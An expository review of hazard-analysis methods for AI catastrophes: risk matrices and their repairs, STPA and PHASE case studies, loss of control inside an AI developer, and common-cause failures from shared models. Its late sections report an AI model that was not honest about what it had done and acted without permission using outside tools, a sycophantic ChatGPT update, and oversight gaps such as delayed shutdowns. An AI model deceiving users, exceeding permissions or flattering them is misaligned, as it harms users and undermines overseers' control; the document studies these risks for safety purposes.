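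When assessors rate a harm from an AI system as "improbable", they may just mean that none of them could think of how it would happen. Leveson cites psychological research showing that people judge events unlikely when no cause comes easily to mind. Assessors also tend to consider failures one at a time. A chatbot company might rate a broken filter as minor because staff read the alerts, and rate missed alerts as minor because there is a filter, without considering what happens if both fail at once.

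### The case for keeping matrices

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that matrices can mislead, especially when the people using them are inexperienced or have an agenda. He still considers them very effective for getting timely results from a workshop and for presenting data. This defence is fair for everyday hazards. Five analysts can fill in a matrix for 50 hazards in an afternoon, and managers who wouldn't read a probability model can see which cells are red.

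Tests of the claim that matrices are easy to understand have so far had mixed results. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, participants saw two flood risks, either in a matrix or in a short paragraph of text, and answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks. Those with a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and those with text averaged 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

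Each level on the scales stood for something five times greater than the one below, but the usual labels, 1 to 5, make the steps look equal. In the second experiment, the researchers relabeled the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and the average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. Text with the new labels and a separate key did about as well as the best matrix, so the labels mattered more than the grid.

Participants saw only one or two risks at a time, and a matrix may help more when there are 50. The experiments also measured how well people read a matrix, not whether they made good decisions with it. But a standard matrix seems to hide how much worse the top level is than the one below, which readers need to know when a risk could be catastrophic.

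### Repairs

The simplest fix is to add severity rows above a single death. If rows began at 1, 100, 10,000 and 1 million deaths, hazards A and B would fall in different rows, and the company could give B the higher priority. The Delphi rubric already has a level for more than a million deaths, and Wisakanto and colleagues' severity scale goes up to 500 million. But these scales still have a top row, and hazards within it still differ enormously in severity.

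Extra rows also make it more important to decide which outcome to rate. Bad advice about medicines usually does no harm, sometimes puts someone in hospital and occasionally kills. The Department of Defense rates severity by what an accident "could" result in. Leveson warns that assuming the worst case gives nearly every event a high severity, while using the expected case may be too optimistic. For AI, an analyst who rates the worst outcome imaginable could put half the hazards in the top row.

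A second repair is to make every band on both axes cover a factor of ten. Analysts can then score each hazard by adding the exponents at the bottom of its two bands, because adding exponents multiplies the underlying numbers. Hazard A has a probability between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² and would kill one person (10⁰), so it scores −3. Hazard B has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and would kill 10⁶ people, so it scores 2 and correctly ranks far above A.

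Each cell still covers a factor of ten in both likelihood and severity, so two hazards with the same score can differ almost a hundredfold in risk. If the ratings are right, the order is always right when scores differ by two or more, although it may be wrong when they differ by one. That would be good enough for most decisions, but a likelihood estimate for an unprecedented attack could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which moves the score by three. The experiments by Sutherland and colleagues suggest that such a matrix should show the actual quantities on its axes, because many readers will otherwise assume the steps are equal.

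A *frequency-severity curve* has no cells. For each number of deaths *N*, it shows how often analysts expect an accident that kills at least *N* people. Suppose one system has both hazards A and B, and their probabilities are yearly. The curve starts at 0.0051 for one death (0.005 + 0.0001), then stays at 0.0001 from two deaths to a million. Someone then draws a line for the highest acceptable frequency, such as 0.01 divided by *N*. At one death the limit is 0.01, so the system passes. At a million deaths the limit is 1 in 100 million, and the system exceeds it by a factor of 10,000.

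Curves can also represent a hazard with many possible severities and let analysts add hazards together, which a matrix can't do. According to an international standard quoted in Vatanpour and colleagues, no particular number of low risks in a matrix makes a medium one. The chatbot company's matrix could be entirely green even if 40 minor hazards together injured thousands of people.

However, a curve needs a frequency for every number of deaths, and for AI the frequencies of the largest death tolls would be mostly guesswork drawn as a smooth line. The limit also depends on a value judgement. Dividing by *N* treats a thousand accidents that each kill one person as equivalent to one accident that kills a thousand, while dividing by *N*² would be much stricter about disasters. A curve of deaths also leaves out harms such as a family's lost benefits or a rigged election.

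Leveson would keep the matrix but replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls. The scale she suggests runs from best to worst: hazards whose causes designers can eliminate, hazards whose causes they can make less common, hazards whose causes they can only detect and respond to, and hazards that only training and procedures can control. She and her colleagues used a more elaborate version for NASA to compare designs for crewed space missions that had no accident history.

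Ranking hazards by the strength of their controls suits AI catastrophes, since a company can inspect its filters even if it can't estimate how many people want to build a pathogen. It would also have exposed the weak controls on the Codex weapons hazard. But it doesn't account for how often people try to get past the controls. A weakly controlled hazard that almost nobody attempts to exploit could rank above a daily attack with fairly strong controls. Leveson's scale also doesn't distinguish one death from a million, so it would need more severity rows.

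The last repair is to set limits that apply however unlikely the hazard is. For example, a company might require its board to approve any hazard that could kill more than a thousand people, and forbid release until at least two independent controls are in place. The Department of Defense uses a milder rule, under which a catastrophic hazard never ranks below "medium" unless designers eliminate it. Such limits would work for hazards B and C even if their estimated probabilities were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

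The word "could" is too broad, because even a chatbot that explains school biology could, by some extremely unlikely route, contribute to a pandemic. If the company excludes hazards with a probability below one in a billion, it has to estimate tiny probabilities again, and its managers have a strong incentive to find that a troublesome hazard falls just below that threshold. A limit based on what the model can do, such as whether it helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory task, would be easier to check. The company would still have to decide how much help is too much, and repeat the test for every new model.

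## Control-structure analysis, from a hospital alarm to loss of control

Unlike a risk matrix, STPA doesn't require analysts to estimate how likely a hazard is, which makes it attractive for AI catastrophes, whose probabilities nobody knows. The method grew out of Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, then look for commands that could lead to a loss. Researchers have tried it on systems as different as a hospital alarm and an AI agent working inside the company that built it.

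STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which a system stays safe as long as something enforces its safety *constraints*, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A constraint can fail even when every part works. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Rental cars parked on a moving ferry met that condition, so the devices disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

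### How the method works

Analysts begin by naming the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard has to be a state of the whole system, such as "aircraft fly too close together". Leveson and Thomas treat "engine failure" and "operator is distracted" as causes, which belong later in the analysis. They advise keeping the list to about ten hazards and linking each to the losses it could lead to. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, such as "aircraft must keep a minimum distance". They add a further constraint for when aircraft do get too close, requiring that someone detect the problem and prevent a collision.

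Next, the analysts draw the control structure. A *controller* is a person, organisation or machine that directs a process by giving commands, called *control actions*. *Feedback* is information that comes back from the process. The controller uses it to maintain a *process model*, its beliefs about the state of the process. In the diagram, controllers with more authority sit higher, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback.

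A wrong process model can turn a sensible command into a dangerous one. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown and a crosswind kept the weight-on-wheels switches from activating, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop faster. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

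The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analysts consider four possibilities:

- The controller doesn't give the command.
- The controller gives it when it is dangerous.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Context matters here, because reversing an aircraft's thrust is safe on the runway but dangerous in the air.

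Finally, the analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect. They can then turn these explanations into design requirements.

### Why STPA does without likelihood

Calculating how often something will fail requires assuming that its failures follow a statistical pattern. Leveson and Thomas think this is reasonable for many mechanical parts, but not for software or people. A faulty program will make the same mistake whenever certain conditions arise, and its past record is weak evidence of how often they will arise in a new setting. Even for hardware, the estimates can be badly wrong. The maker of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

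The definition of a hazard also excludes likelihood. Leveson and Thomas count a state as a hazard if it would lead to a loss in worst-case conditions outside the system. A toxic gas release from a chemical plant is therefore a hazard, even though it may hurt nobody if the wind is favourable. By the same reasoning, "the service gives a user working instructions for a pathogen" is a hazard even if nearly every user who might ask is a harmless student. An analyst cannot remove it from the list of hazards on the grounds that a capable attacker is improbable, whereas a risk matrix that met Cox's conditions would give it the lowest priority.

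### A sepsis alarm for premature babies

Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA for AI in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) and applied it in detail to the sepsis alarm. Premature babies can catch sepsis from their surroundings after the first week of life. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests mostly detect it only once it is well advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, and these can have side effects. A Dutch hospital is developing a linear regression that would warn doctors earlier. The hospital was running it in "shadow mode", in which doctors did not use it for diagnosis, so the analysis describes how they would use it.

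The main loss is the death or injury of a baby. The others are wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation, a breach of privacy and lower quality of care. Rismani and colleagues identified three hazards in clinical use: a doctor misunderstands the alarm, prescribes antibiotics to a baby without sepsis, or diagnoses sepsis too late. By Leveson and Thomas's standard, the doctor's misunderstanding is a cause rather than a hazard. The matching hazard would be something like "a baby with sepsis is not receiving treatment". The slip is small, but it suggests that even experienced analysts can find the categories hard to apply.

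The researchers drew two control structures for the same software. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, they are at the top and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the alarm moves above them and its warnings become commands. A false alarm is probably more dangerous in the second arrangement, even though the software is equally accurate in both.

They found 12 unsafe control actions:

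| Control action | Missing | Wrong | Late | Early or excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders a blood test | A baby who needs the test doesn't get it | A baby has an unnecessary test | The test comes too late | The doctor orders the test prematurely |
| Doctor diagnoses and prescribes | Sepsis goes untreated | The doctor misreads the evidence and treats the wrong condition | The short period for treatment passes | The doctor prescribes before there is enough evidence |
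| Alarm warns of high risk | No warning comes | The alarm is false | The warning comes too late | There are too many warnings |

The loss scenarios connect these rows. If the alarm sounds too often, doctors learn to ignore it. Then, when it sounds for a baby who does have sepsis, nobody reacts and treatment starts too late. An accuracy test of the model alone could give an acceptable result and miss this hazard, which depends on how doctors respond.

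A separate analysis of the training data found a less obvious hazard. Some entries in a baby's medical record exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on those entries could learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. It would do well on old records, but in use it would mostly warn doctors about babies they were already worried about.

### Three cases and four claimed benefits

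The second PHASE case was an artificial pancreas in which a learning algorithm sets the insulin dose without human approval. The hazards were doses that were too large or too small. The researchers first analysed only the device and found 17 unsafe control actions but no social or ethical risks. When they widened the analysis to patient care, they found that doctors might prescribe the device to unsuitable patients or withhold it from people who would benefit.

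The third case was the use of image generators for film storyboards. The researchers decided that "use of the demo" was too vague to analyse, because people can use such a tool for almost anything. They narrowed the analysis to making and publishing one output, where someone clearly controls the prompt, the filters and the decision to publish.

Rismani and colleagues adapted each of the four steps for AI. They added social harms to the usual losses. They drew boundaries around how people develop and use a model, because developers control the data but have limited control over what the model learns. They let a component change roles, as the alarm does, and judged control actions partly by their social context. Finally, they added loss scenarios in which a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards after retraining or wider use. This last change seems the most important for catastrophes, because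 conventional STPA usually deals with systems whose abilities are fixed.

They claim four benefits for the result. Analysts can find hazards that arise when several small problems combine, and can include social causes, such as a launch date that leaves no time for review. Analysts can also trace a harm to whoever could prevent it, which for a missed diagnosis might be the people who collected the data, the developers, or whoever trains doctors to read the alarm. Finally, analysts can update the diagram as the system changes.

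The examples make these claims plausible, but the evidence is the researchers' own reflection on analyses that one of them led. They improved the guideline after trying it with graduate students, but didn't test whether hospitals that use PHASE harm fewer babies. The guideline also stops before the writing of safety requirements, which is where most of the practical benefit should come.

### Loss of control inside an AI developer

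In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They considered estimating the probability of this, but found no accepted way to break loss of control into steps and no past catastrophe to learn from.

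They reconstructed the company from laws and public sources, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their findings therefore concern what developers have published, and a real company's internal arrangements may be better or worse.

The clearest findings came from STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a written description. The analysts check whether each control action has a controller and feedback, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in a model with 21 control relationships. The published documents were fairly detailed about technical controls but much thinner on who sets the policies behind them. Four duties had no named holder:

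- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the AI may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of AI and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

A control without a named owner is a problem even if everyone at the company behaves responsibly. Suppose ten managers each approve a small, sensible exception to the AI's access policy. If nobody owns the policy, nobody may notice that the exceptions together give the AI far more access than anyone intended.

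Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents name an executive who can widen deployment, by allowing temporary internal use before a full audit, but no one who can narrow it. In their own table of control relationships, however, the same executive decides whether to authorise or restrict the scope of deployment. Their finding that the documents don't say who can pause a model already in use is better supported. A company may well have such a person, but outsiders can't hold an unnamed person to account or check whether that person also has to meet a launch deadline.

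For the STPA itself, Carlucci and colleagues used three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the AI agent. One unsafe control action is a shutdown command that the safety staff give only after the harm has happened. The staff may have recognised the danger in time but had to wait for an internal approval. This has the same form as a blood test that comes too late:

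| | Sepsis alarm | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Doctor | Safety and security staff |
| Control action | Order a blood test | Shut down the agent |
| Feedback | The alarm and the baby's symptoms | Reports on the agent's work |
| Process model | How ill the doctor thinks the baby is | What the staff think the agent can do |
| Unsafe control action | The test comes too late | The shutdown comes too late |
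| Loss | A baby dies | People lose control of the company's code |

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts look for ways that ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. They found that pressure to work faster could weaken several safeguards at once, even if each change looked reasonable. An analyst who treated those safeguards as independent would then underestimate the risk. FRAM relies on watching how people actually work, but the researchers had only documents, so they could show how the safeguards might weaken but not that this is happening.

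### Loss of control as a broken constraint

"Loss of control" can mean a powerful AI suddenly escaping from a laboratory, or a society slowly coming to depend on AI that it can no longer direct. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use STAMP to describe both. In each case, controllers fail to keep a system within its safety constraints. The losses can include economic collapse, authoritarian rule or human extinction.

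Barrett and colleagues sort the causes by their place in the control loop. Regulators may fail to agree on a constraint. A company may know it should switch off an AI system but be unwilling to lose the revenue, or a hospital may be unable to do without the service. A government may drop a rule after several years without an accident, mistaking good luck for proof that the rule was unnecessary. The controller's process model can also be wrong. The safeguards may be too weak if the controller underestimates what an AI system can do, while overestimating it may lead the controller to give the system a job it can't do, such as answering questions about drug interactions. The same type of cause can therefore lead to one injured patient or to a catastrophe.

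Barrett and colleagues also stress that a control structure can decline gradually, with several weaknesses building up before one event exposes them all. Because fixing only the immediate cause of that event would leave the other weaknesses in place, they recommend regular audits and a safety review whenever the system changes.

The paper's detailed analysis covers only a simple loop in which people control a process that contains AI. It leaves out both the regulators who oversee those people and the interactions between multiple AIs. The trial case was a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. The paper does not compare its framework with alternatives.

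Barrett and colleagues leave open whether control-structure analysis would work for an AI far more capable than people. They note that a chief executive can direct an organisation of thousands of people that is collectively more intelligent than any executive. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because the members of an organisation work at human speed and many of them can object to or report a bad plan. Barrett and colleagues suggest that if no effective control structure is possible, trying to draw one might at least persuade the designers not to build the system.

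### Where catastrophes drop out

The same STPA steps worked for one baby's treatment and for an AI agent inside its developer, so the method seems to pass the coverage test easily. However, Carlucci and colleagues list only six losses, none of them a death: intellectual property, compliance with the company's own ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and control over the company's code and infrastructure. They accept that this appears to understate the stakes, but they leave loss of life and loss of human control over the planet to a higher-level analysis in which society is the stakeholder. They argue that combining the levels would make the analysis too diffuse to yield useful requirements.

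The system boundary therefore determined whether the analysis included catastrophes, although STPA didn't require this. Leveson and Thomas use the boundary to limit only the *hazards*, so the *losses* can happen anywhere and matter to anyone, including people in a city downwind of a nuclear plant.

An AI developer could do the same. One of the hazards in the 2026 study is that safeguards don't match the AI model's abilities. The company could trace that hazard to "thousands of people die" as well as to lost revenue by adding one line to its list of losses. Working out how the deaths would happen might need a separate analysis of attackers, hospitals and governments. But if the company leaves the deaths out, its managers will judge the safeguards by what their failure would cost the company.

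The higher-level analysis would treat regulators as controllers, companies as the process they control, and incident reports as feedback. Carlucci and colleagues didn't carry it out, and Barrett and colleagues left that layer out of scope. STPA can include catastrophes, and Barrett and colleagues list extinction as a loss, but these studies have not analysed in detail the level at which a government would try to prevent one.

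### Long lists

STPA produces a lot of material. The three parts of the sepsis analysis (data, model development and clinical use) yielded 33 unsafe control actions. The PHASE guideline says that analysts can usually find at least two to five loss scenarios for each, which would mean 66 to 165 scenarios for one fairly simple alarm. Carlucci and colleagues produced about 250 scenarios from only seven control actions. They used a language model to help write the scenarios and a second instance to group them into 35 types. They warn that using a language model can skew which scenarios analysts consider.

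A long list can still be incomplete. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, because the written analysis lets others check each judgement. They did not measure how much the results would differ.

Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts work separately and compare their lists. The overlap between the lists could also give a rough estimate of how many hazards everyone missed. Suppose two analysts each find 40 hazards, and 20 appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first analyst's hazards, so may have found about half of all hazards, which would put the total at about 80. Together they have found 60, so about 20 are still missing. This estimate assumes that the analysts work independently and that every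 hazard is equally easy to find. Strange catastrophes are probably harder to find than everyday errors, so the true number missing is likely to be higher.

Ranking the results is also difficult. Leveson and Thomas say analysts can rank the losses and then give each finding the priority of the losses it leads to, but many findings may then get the same priority. For example, all three hazards in the clinical use of the sepsis alarm can lead to a baby's death. In the 2026 study, seven of the eight hazards can lead to loss of control over the company's code, and all eight can damage its reputation.

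Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings, because they had no data on frequencies or consequences and did not want to imply false precision. They leave ranking to companies with access to internal records. A company then has to consider likelihood, which STPA had allowed everyone to set aside, or use something like Leveson's scale for the strength of controls. A rare hazard stays on the list, but it could be scenario 140 of 165, and the analysts may never get to it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* offers the best partial answer, which is that a company can start with its worst losses and add others later.

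### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every comparison with older techniques it found all the causes the others found and many more, and took much less time and money. This is a very strong claim, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops to support it.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reported more modest results. Participants who used STPA on safety-critical software were 12% more effective than those who used FMEA and 21% more effective than those who used fault trees. But STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA on average, which contradicts the claim about time, at least for a short exercise. Participants did not find any of the methods significantly easier to understand or use. The percentages don't measure how important the extra findings were.

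For AI, the evidence is the analysts' own judgement. After trying both methods on image generators, Rismani and colleagues considered STPA better structured and better at finding hazards in how a company organises its work.

FMEA is broader than its critics sometimes suggest. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* explains that hospital teams apply FMEA to every step of a treatment, which can catch a nurse's mistake as well as a broken machine. It is less likely to catch an error in the plan itself when every step is carried out as planned.

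Companies have also reported good experiences with STPA. Two Google engineers applied it part-time for five months to the reliability of a service and found several defects. Finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that judgement was made in hindsight and there was no parallel FMEA for comparison. The self-driving car company Waymo used STPA, FMEA and fault trees together. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), STPA "may be better able" than traditional methods to spot dangerous interactions.

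On this evidence, STPA is probably somewhat better than FMEA at finding problems in software and between teams, but somewhat slower. The evidence comes from everyday engineering problems, so it gives little indication of which method would find more of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

### Can a model be safe by itself?

Supporters of STPA often go further and argue that testing an AI model can't establish its safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes this argument against the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts. Dobbe objects that the review concentrates on technical fixes. Its definition of a "system" includes the model, filters and interface but not the user, and its definition of safety is mainly about avoiding harmful outputs.

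Dobbe sees this as the confusion of safety with reliability that Leveson warned against. A face-recognition system can work perfectly while a government uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. Dobbe also criticises the review for discussing malfunctions in terms of what *users* intend. Once developers know that their product gives wrong answers, they can foresee the resulting harm, and Dobbe thinks they should be responsible for preventing it.

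Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that for many safety-critical jobs people should use simpler models or no AI at all. This is good advice for a hospital choosing a sepsis alarm, because the staff can define the task, test a small model and decide what a doctor should do when the alarm sounds.

The criticism is a little unfair to the review, which recognised the need for system-safety approaches and discussed competitive pressure on companies. Dobbe credits it with recognising that need but regrets that the executive summary doesn't mention it. The review also stated that the best technical methods often have highly significant limitations. Carlucci and colleagues are milder than Dobbe and recommend combining tests of the model with analysis of the organisation around it.

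That combination seems right especially for catastrophes. A pharmacist may catch a chatbot's mistake about a dose, but if a criminal steals a model that can help make a pathogen, most of the surrounding controls no longer apply. The company's best chance to prevent the harm comes earlier, when it decides whether to train the model and how to protect it. To make those decisions well, it has to know what the model can do. In STPA's terms, tests of the model are feedback to the people who make those decisions, and a control structure without such tests would be incomplete.

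## How frequent harms and catastrophes are connected

An everyday harm can be an early sign of a catastrophe, share a cause with one, or be one of many small harms that build up into one. It can also be unrelated to any catastrophe. Complaints to the chatbot company about bad advice might therefore be useful even to an analyst who cares only about catastrophes, depending on how the harms are connected to them.

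| Relation | Hypothetical AI example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Early sign | An AI agent exceeds its permissions on a small task, and a later one does so while running a power grid | The behaviour takes more serious forms in more capable models, and its rate predicts them |
| Shared cause | Training that rewards pleasing people makes a chatbot flatter users, and makes a model that reviews safety reports approve dangerous ones | Changing the training reduces both |
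| Accumulation | Millions of people gradually stop checking what chatbots tell them, until few can recognise a fake emergency warning | Repeated measurements show damage building up faster than people recover |
| Unrelated | A chatbot gets a drug interaction wrong, and spies steal the model to design a pathogen | The causes don't overlap, and fixing one leaves the other just as likely |

Real cases are harder to classify. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. These behaviors look like small versions of what people fear from loss of control,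 but Pearl thought the model had mostly just made mistakes.

The published facts fit two explanations of why an agent oversteps. It may misunderstand what the user allows, in which case clearer instructions should help, or it may recognise that the user would object and carry on anyway. Researchers could forbid the action outright, then check whether the agent still takes it and whether it admits it. If more capable models broke the rule more often and hid it better, the small incidents would be good evidence about the catastrophe. A fall in incidents would be weaker evidence of safety, because the company might have trained away only the cases it could see.

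### One fault and a million users

Shared causes also affect how many people a failure harms at once. Suppose a million people use a service, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm each year. The expected number of victims is then 100 a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 10, so nearly every year has between 70 and 130 victims.

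Now suppose the only possible failure is a fault in the model that harms either everyone or no one, and it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Each user's risk and the average number of people harmed per year are the same as before, but when the fault occurs, it harms a million people. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. A more realistic scenario combines mostly independent harms with a much rarer shared fault.

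| | Independent failures | One shared fault | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's yearly risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected victims per year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Victims in a typical year | About 100 | None | About 99 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a year with a million victims | Practically zero | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

A risk matrix based on risk per user would rate all three the same, even though hospitals could treat a hundred poisoned patients spread over a year but not a million in one week.

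With the mixture, the company's records would look almost identical to those of a company with independent failures, because ten years of data would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the bad year. The company therefore can't find the shared fault by counting injuries, but might find it by investigating them. If 30 of the 99 injuries involved the same database of drug interactions, analysts could ask what would happen if an update corrupted the whole database.

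ChatGPT has already had a mild failure of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update on 25 April 2025 that made the model too agreeable. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week with a single default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

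The shared model put a very large number of people at risk, but one correction to it could also reach all of them. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes the same trade-off for insurers. An error in one model can enter several companies' calculations at once, and they can all benefit when the developer fixes it. Changing vendors may not help an insurer avoid the error, because the new vendor may use the same underlying model.

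### Separate models may not fail separately

If ten unconnected models each served 100,000 of the million users, a fault in one would harm at most 100,000 people. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that even models from different developers may share weaknesses.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for such shared weaknesses in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise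 because certain wrong answers are more tempting, presumably to people as well.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the firms may have been right to reject them. But a qualified applicant whom one model ranked too low would have had much less chance of getting an interview at another firm.

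*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two forecasters who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since both would be wrong by the same amount each time.

Similar errors matter for catastrophes because companies use some models to check others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If the chatbot company's filter runs on a model that makes the same mistakes as the chatbot, the filter could fail to block a harmful request that the chatbot fails to refuse.

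In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated AI agents that deal with customers to produce illustrative figures for the shared exposure. In the simulation, a single agent needs the equivalent of $2,245 in reserve against severe losses. With 256 independent agents, losses average out and the reserve drops to $153 per agent. When all 256 share a base model, it drops only to $782 per agent. Adding more agents would not reduce the reserve to the level for independent agents, because each new agent would have the same fault.

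Nagaraj and Lee conclude that companies have to limit in advance how much they depend on any one model, because monitoring can't remove the shared risk. This is convincing for actions that nobody can reverse or intercept, but less so for a fault like ChatGPT's flattery, where withdrawing the update could at least stop further harm. They also note that a shared model attracts attackers, who may be able to reach many more victims for the same effort.

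### How small harms might build up

Small harms can add up to a large one without any single serious incident. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would approve them all. But over many sessions, the user finds it harder to consider any other explanation for the disagreement.

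Adding up small failures would miss this, because the order of the replies matters and later ones can undo the damage. Li and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure users before they start using AI, measure them repeatedly afterwards, and separate the effects of AI from the reasons people turned to it. In a four-week experiment they cite, the type of chatbot use that researchers assigned had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have been lonelier to begin with. Another study lasting three weeks found that flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with human company. Neither result comes close to establishing a catastrophe, and Li and colleagues accept that nobody has demonstrated the full feedback loop.

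The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh takes accumulation much further. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways in which AI might cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In the *decisive* version, one superintelligent system abruptly causes the disaster, and its reach is so wide that nothing stops it. In the *accumulative* version, many ordinary AI systems do limited damage in different parts of society, and the damage interacts. The argument has roughly four premises:

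1. AI causes many limited disruptions to the economy, politics and security.
2. These disruptions spread and reinforce one another, because the systems they affect depend on each other.
3. The damage builds up faster than institutions repair it, so society becomes more fragile.
4. Eventually, a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed public trust, and surveillance is everywhere. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official instructions, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

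The scenario could support the fourth premise better. Kasirzadeh says a modest shock could be enough once society is fragile. But simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so a reader could reasonably put much of the blame on the cyberattack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes a slow loss of human control, cites her hypothesis as related work.

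### Present AI as a risk factor

A more modest argument is that today's AI makes *other* catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term *risk factor* for something that may not destroy humanity's future by itself, but raises the chance that something else will, or weakens people's ability to respond.

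Frequent harms from AI could contribute to a catastrophe that has a separate cause by weakening society's defences against it. For example, recommendation systems could spread false medical claims, so that fewer people accept vaccines and a new virus kills more people than it otherwise would. Rivalry over AI might similarly increase the risk of nuclear war or encourage developers to neglect safety. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively consider tension between states the most important factor to research, because it could affect five of the six sources of existential risk they examine. The vaccine and nuclear war scenarios don't require AI to be more capable than it was in 2022, but neglecting safety would lead to catastrophe only if it continued until developers were building AGI.

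The added risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the size of each effect. Suppose the chance of an existential pandemic this century is 1 in 1,000 if the public cooperates with health measures and 3 in 1,000 if it doesn't. If AI raises the chance of non-cooperation from 20% to 30%, the total risk rises from 1.4 to 1.6 in 1,000. That increase of 1 in 5,000 would be well worth preventing. If AI raises the chance of non-cooperation only to 21%, the causal story is just as plausible, but the increase in total risk is 1 in 50,000.

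### Adaptation and missing measurements

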